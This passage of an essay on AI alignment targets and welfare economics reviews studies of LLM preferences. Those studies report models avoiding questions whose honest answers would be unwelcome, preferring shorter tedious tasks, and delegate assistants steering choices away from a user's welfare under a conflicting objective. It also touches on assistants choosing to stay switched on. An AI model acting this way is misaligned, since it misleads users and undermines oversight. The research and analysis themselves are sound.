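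They are concerned with externalities, meaning effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. Losing the rent would be an externality for Hana. Greg may already care about her, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the evening is worth 10 units to him and the rent is worth 15 to her. If he gives her loss half the weight of his own gain, the balance is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and he bets. If her loss counts in full, the balance is −5. Adding these numbers assumes that his units and hers are comparable.

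Korinek and Balwit don't expect society to agree on a complete ranking of what AI systems might do, partly because of Arrow's theorem. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the part of the ranking that people agree on. Most people would probably agree that an assistant shouldn't help Greg gamble Hana's rent without her knowledge. They would disagree about whether it should help him gamble his own money, so the approach gives no answer there, though society may agree to leave such choices to individuals. Requiring near-universal agreement instead of unanimity gives more guidance but overrules a few dissenters.

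The approach does not forbid every harm either. A firm whose AI system wins customers from a rival harms that rival, but most societies allow such competition.

Governments can impose norms on the people who operate AI systems or directly on the systems. Korinek and Balwit think norms on the systems are becoming more important, partly because some operators ignore the rules. These norms can also be easier to enforce. They note that bias is easier to establish in an algorithm's lending decisions than in those of individual loan officers. A regulator could similarly send an assistant a thousand requests like Greg's and count how often it helped.

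### Who decides about Greg

| Approach | What the assistant needs to know | Who settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | What Greg wants, and which of his preferences counts | Greg, or whoever chooses among his preferences |
| Role-based standards | Its role, Greg's values and the agreed rules | The people who negotiate the standard |
| Thick models of value | Greg's reasons, and how they compare with other values | Those who define a value and judge which is wiser |
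| Incomplete contracts | Greg's instructions, and the laws and customs around them | Lawmakers, courts and the community |
| Social alignment | Effects on Hana and others, and where society agrees | Political institutions |

An assistant that didn't know about the rent would probably get the case wrong under any of these approaches except the crudest form of preference satisfaction. LaCroix treats missing information as a separate source of misalignment, which can arise even when a system has the right objective. But an assistant that collects this information by checking every bet against a couple's bank account intrudes on their privacy.

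### The case for keeping preferences

As Ben's reason for cycling shows, a preference need not be selfish. Greg can have preferences about Hana's security, fairness, or how his assistant should treat him. If he told the assistant in January to refuse any later request to go over the limit, it can refuse tonight and still follow one of his preferences. On this defence, a system that finds him the site has taken too narrow a view of his preferences, and nobody needs to replace them with another target.

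Edelman and colleagues accept that preference models can include concern for other people, but object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so that a serious argument about free speech looks like a difference in taste. A defender of these models can put the reasons into the description of the options, as economists do when they distinguish "3 dollars in a raw deal" from "3 dollars". That may be enough to represent most values, but it doesn't tell developers which questions to ask. To learn whether Greg values reliability, for example, someone must think of asking him to choose between a night's betting and keeping a promise.

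The stronger defence of preferences as a target concerns power. Greg can correct an assistant that serves his preferences by telling it what he wants, but if it follows a standard of good assistance, he has to persuade whoever wrote the standard. Ivan, who gambles harmlessly, has good reason to fear a standard written by people who disapprove of gambling.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the worry and warn of a "tyranny of creator values", which they expect from a single powerful system that claims to maximise everyone's preferences. They think negotiated standards would help to prevent it, but that depends on who negotiates. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) warns that participatory methods leave communities to articulate their own values, so the result may depend on whether they have the institutions to do it. Hana, for example, probably can't send a lawyer to every consultation,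 as a betting company can. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar danger in relying on one supposedly benevolent operator, who becomes a dictator if he is wrong about what society wants.

Preference-based methods don't remove this power either, since developers choose the raters and write the questions. A reasonable compromise would be to let users set their own limits and change them after a delay, and to keep imposed standards mainly for requests that affect people like Hana, who have no say in them.

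### A theory of value for an economy with general AI

Greg's losses are income for the betting company and add to measured national output. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that such gaps between economic measures and people's lives may widen sharply if AI systems can do most cognitive work. Labour would become a poor guide to what a product is worth, and wages a poor way to share out what the economy produces. A medical discovery might cost almost nothing to copy and still save many lives. Smith made a similar point about water, which is cheap but very useful, but Ruan expects it to apply to far more of the economy. AI systems that shape what people want would also make people's choices weaker evidence of their welfare.

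The proposed replacement, Flourishing Value Theory, defines the value of an action or institution as the difference it makes to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish. It considers who gains and who loses, and requires actions and institutions to stay within social and environmental limits. The theory builds on the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum. An evaluator reports physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary effects separately, and combines them into one score only for a particular decision. The theory still treats prices and profits as useful but partial signals of value.

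The theory also sets floors, below which gains elsewhere can't automatically make up for a loss. Suppose a betting app gives 10,000 people one unit of benefit each and ruins 20 others, who lose 200 units each. The total is 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, but the ruined users fall below a floor, so the positive total alone doesn't justify the app. Ruan allows floors to take several forms, including a veto and a steep penalty, and these can give opposite results. A veto blocks the app, but a penalty that doubles each ruined user's loss still leaves a total of 2,000 and permits it.

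Measuring value by the difference an action makes raises a problem in Greg's case as well. If he would have found another site within a minute, it matters little whether the assistant helps or refuses. That may be the right way to estimate the harm, but many people would still think the assistant shouldn't take part.

Ruan leaves the equations and the calibration against data to later work. Ruan does compare two imaginary firms that use identical AI systems to halve the hours of work per unit of output. One quickly makes workers redundant, while the other shares the gains and shortens the working week. The second firm comes out better, but Ruan stipulates its benefits, so the comparison illustrates the theory without testing it. Ruan's proposed research includes phased introductions of AI with comparison groups, and experiments on whether developers, workers or citizens should choose the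 weights. Until researchers have done some of this work, nobody will know whether different evaluators would reach similar verdicts on the same system, or whether those verdicts would predict how people's lives go.

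## Testing whether AI systems have preferences

Whatever target developers set for an AI system, they still have to find out what the trained system tends to choose. Researchers have begun to do this with tests that economists designed for people. In most of this work, saying that a model prefers A to B means only that it is disposed to choose A over B.

### Budgets and forced choices

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide a series of budgets, for example between two risky assets. They changed the prices each time and checked the choices against the axioms of revealed preference. The model was more consistent than the people who took a parallel test, but it became less consistent when the prompt presented the prices in a less familiar way.

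Very simple behaviour can get a high score on such a test. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods gets a perfect score, because it buys exactly what a shopper who ranked bundles by xy, the product of the two quantities, would buy.

Budget tests also cover only a few goods. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, covered far more by asking 23 language models to choose between written outcomes. They wrote 500 of these, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave the model two outcomes at a time and required it to answer "A" or "B" for the one it would prefer. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

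They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

### What a coherence score measures

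One measure of coherence is how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices. Another is how often its choices among three outcomes are circular, as when it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choosing at random within each pair would make a quarter of all triples circular. For the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1 per cent. Both measures improved as models became more capable.

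These models were clearly not answering at random, but a coherence score shows only that some single ordering fits their answers. A program that always picked the description that comes first in the alphabet would never produce a circle either, and a utility function would predict every one of its choices. To learn whether the ordering concerns the outcomes or only the words, a researcher has to describe the same outcomes differently, and to learn whether it guides anything else the model does, she has to look at other behaviour.

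Mazeika and colleagues took some steps in that direction by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance for a long list of options, but the models were still only stating what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

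Their best-known result is an estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they assumed that the utility of saving N people from a country is a ln N + b. When two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b's. A large rate can therefore result from strong favouritism or from choices that depend little on the number of people saved. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.46, the exchange rate is about ten to one, but with the variances used above, the model would choose the favoured country just 68 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal. The prompt also did not let the model answer that the lives were worth the same.

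### Making the model do what it chose

People sometimes say they would prefer one thing and then choose another, so economists like to give participants what they pick. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) similarly had each of 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start the one it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative jobs needed equally long answers. The difference was larger in more capable models.

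In another experiment, each model chose which question to answer from each of 900 pairs. Models tended to choose requests to explain a concept over requests for product recommendations or ethical judgements. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, although a model that avoids such questions when it can may still answer them honestly when it must.

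The favourite category was one that Wang and colleagues call leisure. They had told models to write whatever they liked, then composed questions that would lead to similar writing. The labelling model classed 84 per cent of the 400 free essays as contemplative. Models produced the same kind of text in two different settings, which is better evidence of a stable disposition than either setting would provide alone. It does not establish the enjoyment that the word "leisure" suggests.

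A third experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on 44 occupations. Models favoured scientific and technical work over real estate, though they agreed with one another less about tasks than about questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that their design gives models a reason to choose truthfully, because the choice has consequences for them. This argument works for people because experimenters pay them in money or goods they are known to want. Having to convert 40 temperatures gives a model such a reason only if it already prefers to avoid the task, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. The results are useful even without that argument, since someone who uses an AI agent for tedious work has reason to care if it tends to pick the shorter job.

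### When answers change with the question

Several models in these experiments strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues corrected for this in their preference scores but not in their count of circular choices. On the questions, more capable models made fewer circular choices, with a correlation of −0.67 across all 20 models and −0.60 across the 14 without a strong position bias. On the professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. More capable models may therefore seem more coherent partly because they pick by position less often.

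Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the format of the questions also had a large effect on models' answers to surveys of cultural values. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which uses models' choices to infer what they would pay, cites several studies in which giving a model a persona or examples substantially changed the preferences it expressed.

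People's answers also depend on how a choice is presented, as the students' valuations of coffee mugs did. But when a person changes her answer about the mug, an economist can still look at her life outside the experiment for other evidence of what she wants.

### Rankings that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for such evidence in the quality of models' work. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, using outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or religion. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

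They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced them. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the quality of the entries could vary at all.

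| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a special effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result in the first row is no better than chance. A bigger gap between the two utilities didn't help, and the models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize. The plea for effort shows that they could have done better.

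Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent rankings aren't evidence of an effect on behaviour in other contexts. That is hard to dispute for the rankings and tasks they tested. But a conscientious human translator might do equally good work whichever charity the sponsor supported, and that wouldn't show that she had no opinion about the charities. The experiment also left out the most advanced models because of their cost.

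Some preferences do carry over into action. The last row of the table suggests that models write worse when success would pay for something harmful. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Katarina Slama and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

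Models' answers and choices also differ when money is involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The most consistent mismatch between predicted and actual choices was in how much the model earned for itself.

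Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, started from decisions instead. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. Asking for both deals with the problem raised by the man who drank poison, which is that the same choice can reflect different beliefs. If a model puts the probability of heart disease at 20 per cent and still diagnoses it, it acts as if a missed case were at least four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

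Many of the models were fairly, though not fully, consistent by this standard. But all of them struggled to describe how they weighed different errors in their decisions, or to weigh them differently when prompted to. A hospital that asked such a model how it weighs missed cases could therefore get an answer that doesn't match its diagnoses.

### A goal, an imitation or a product of the test

A model that had an outcome as a goal should act to bring it about in many settings, including ones where nobody asks for its opinion. Avoiding harm comes closest to being such a goal, and developers deliberately train models to do it. In the evidence so far, models don't act on their rankings of nationalities in this way.

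Imitation of human text explains more. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. They still argue that coherence shows more than "parroting", but a good imitation of a consistent person would be consistent too. Coherence does suggest that a model isn't copying a different writer each time it answers, since mixing people's opinions can produce circular preferences, as it did for Ann, Bob and Cleo.

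Wang and colleagues think imitation can't easily explain the aversion to tedium, since developers train models to act as helpful assistants, who ought to accept dull work. But models first learn from a great deal of text in which people complain about dull work, and later training may not have removed all of its influence. Testing the same models before that later training would help settle the question, but Wang and colleagues had no access to those versions.

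The remaining possibility is that the test creates the ranking. Someone forced to choose between 500 unfamiliar charities might adopt a quick rule, such as favouring the poorest country, and give consistent answers that she had never thought of before and would never act on. This seems to be the best explanation for the exchange rates for lives. It is less plausible for the choice of questions, because models from different companies largely agreed and had to write the answers.

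The same model may have something like a goal about harm, a distaste for tedium learned by imitation, and a ranking of nationalities that appears mainly in the experiment. A disposition that began as imitation can matter as much as any other if it affects what an agent does.

### Whether training makes coherence unsurprising

Smart and colleagues find results like Mazeika's unsurprising. Developers train models by methods that assume utility theory, so the models naturally come to fit it.

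In RLHF, a language model can maximise reward without having consistent preferences, because the reward model's scores for different requests don't have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the reward model gives the highest score to "tea" when the choice is tea or coffee, to "coffee" when it is coffee or juice, and to "juice" when it is juice or tea. A language model that earned the maximum reward every time would choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, so its choices wouldn't give a consistent ranking of drinks, let alone of states of the world. The training method alone also can't explain why more capable models are more coherent, because developers train weaker ones in much the same way.

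Smart and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that coherence has ordinary causes. Raters who mostly agree and developers who correct contradictions would both make a model's answers more consistent. In that case, coherence is a real finding but weak evidence that a model has developed goals of its own.

### Having a utility function and having welfare

A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts as if it ranked temperatures by how close they are to 20. The ranking is complete and transitive, but nobody thinks the thermostat is better off when the room is at 20 degrees.

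If welfare is preference satisfaction and a preference is only a pattern of choices, then the thermostat has welfare. Most people would rather conclude that a preference matters for welfare only if it involves something more, such as a mind that cares about the result. A hedonist would ask whether the system feels anything, which forced choices don't measure. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if a model's rankings don't motivate it, it may also lack the feelings that accompany motivation in people. That is a reasonable inference about those rankings, but it doesn't rule out feelings unconnected with them.

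### Choosing on someone else's behalf

When an AI system chooses for a person, its choices may not reveal her preferences either. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines what this does to the first welfare theorem, which states that under ideal conditions a competitive market reaches a result that no Pareto improvement can better. The theorem takes for granted that whoever chooses is also the one whose welfare counts. Perrier calls an AI system that chooses for somebody a delegate, and defines its divergence as

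D = U − W

where U is the delegate's objective and W is the welfare of the person it acts for. Both have to be on the same scale for the subtraction to mean anything.

Suppose a traveller's welfare would be 8 if she took the train and 6 if she flew, and her booking assistant adds 3 points for any flight that earns the assistant's supplier a commission. The assistant scores the train at 8 and the flight at 9, so it books the flight. An economist who read the purchase as her revealed preference would wrongly conclude that she prefers flying to taking the train.

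*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) shows why this matters for taxes. Suppose Jane and Kofi have the same wage and both work 45 hours a week, and each person's welfare falls by the square of the gap between actual and ideal hours. Jane's ideal is 45 hours and Kofi's is 35, but the assistant that books Kofi's shifts favours longer hours. If a tax rise leads both to work an hour less, Jane loses 1 unit of welfare from the change in hours, while Kofi gains 19, because his loss falls from 100 to 81. Jane and Kofi have equal incomes both before and after the change, so a tax office that sees only incomes can't tell that it helped one and hurt the other.

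Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 trials in which five AI models chose work schedules for imaginary workers. When told only to serve the worker, the models picked the highest-scoring schedule every time. When they were also given a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly picked the highest-scoring schedule, GLM tended to move down the income scale, a small GPT model tended to move up, and Qwen moved in both directions. These differences show that knowing an assistant's instructions isn't enough to predict which way it will err. The researchers invented the scores, so the trials don't measure how much real workers would lose.

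### Whose satisfaction counts

Perrier distinguishes who chooses from who has welfare. In his model, before the market opens, somebody must classify each AI system as a tool, a delegate or a being whose welfare counts, and a system that bargains very well can still be a tool.

The classification changes what counts as a Pareto improvement. Suppose an owner would save £10 a month by switching off an assistant that consistently chooses to stay on. Switching it off is a Pareto improvement if only people's welfare counts, but not if the assistant's welfare counts too and the assistant would be worse off. Economists can apply the theorem under either classification, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

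Even if everyone agreed to count the assistant, they might not know which of its preferences to use. In a companion paper on the second welfare theorem, which concerns reaching a chosen distribution through markets, Perrier (2026) considers systems whose choices fit different rankings in different contexts. Such systems require a rule for selecting the ranking that represents their welfare, and the rule has to resist manipulation. The same problem arises with people, as it did when Mary's preferred health plan depended on her employer's default.

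Developers also have far more control over an AI system's preferences than an employer has over Mary's. A company could train its assistants to choose to be switched off, then claim that every shutdown was good for them. If the assistants have any welfare, anyone who thought Jayamma's contentment at the brick kiln didn't prove she was well treated should be at least as suspicious of that claim.
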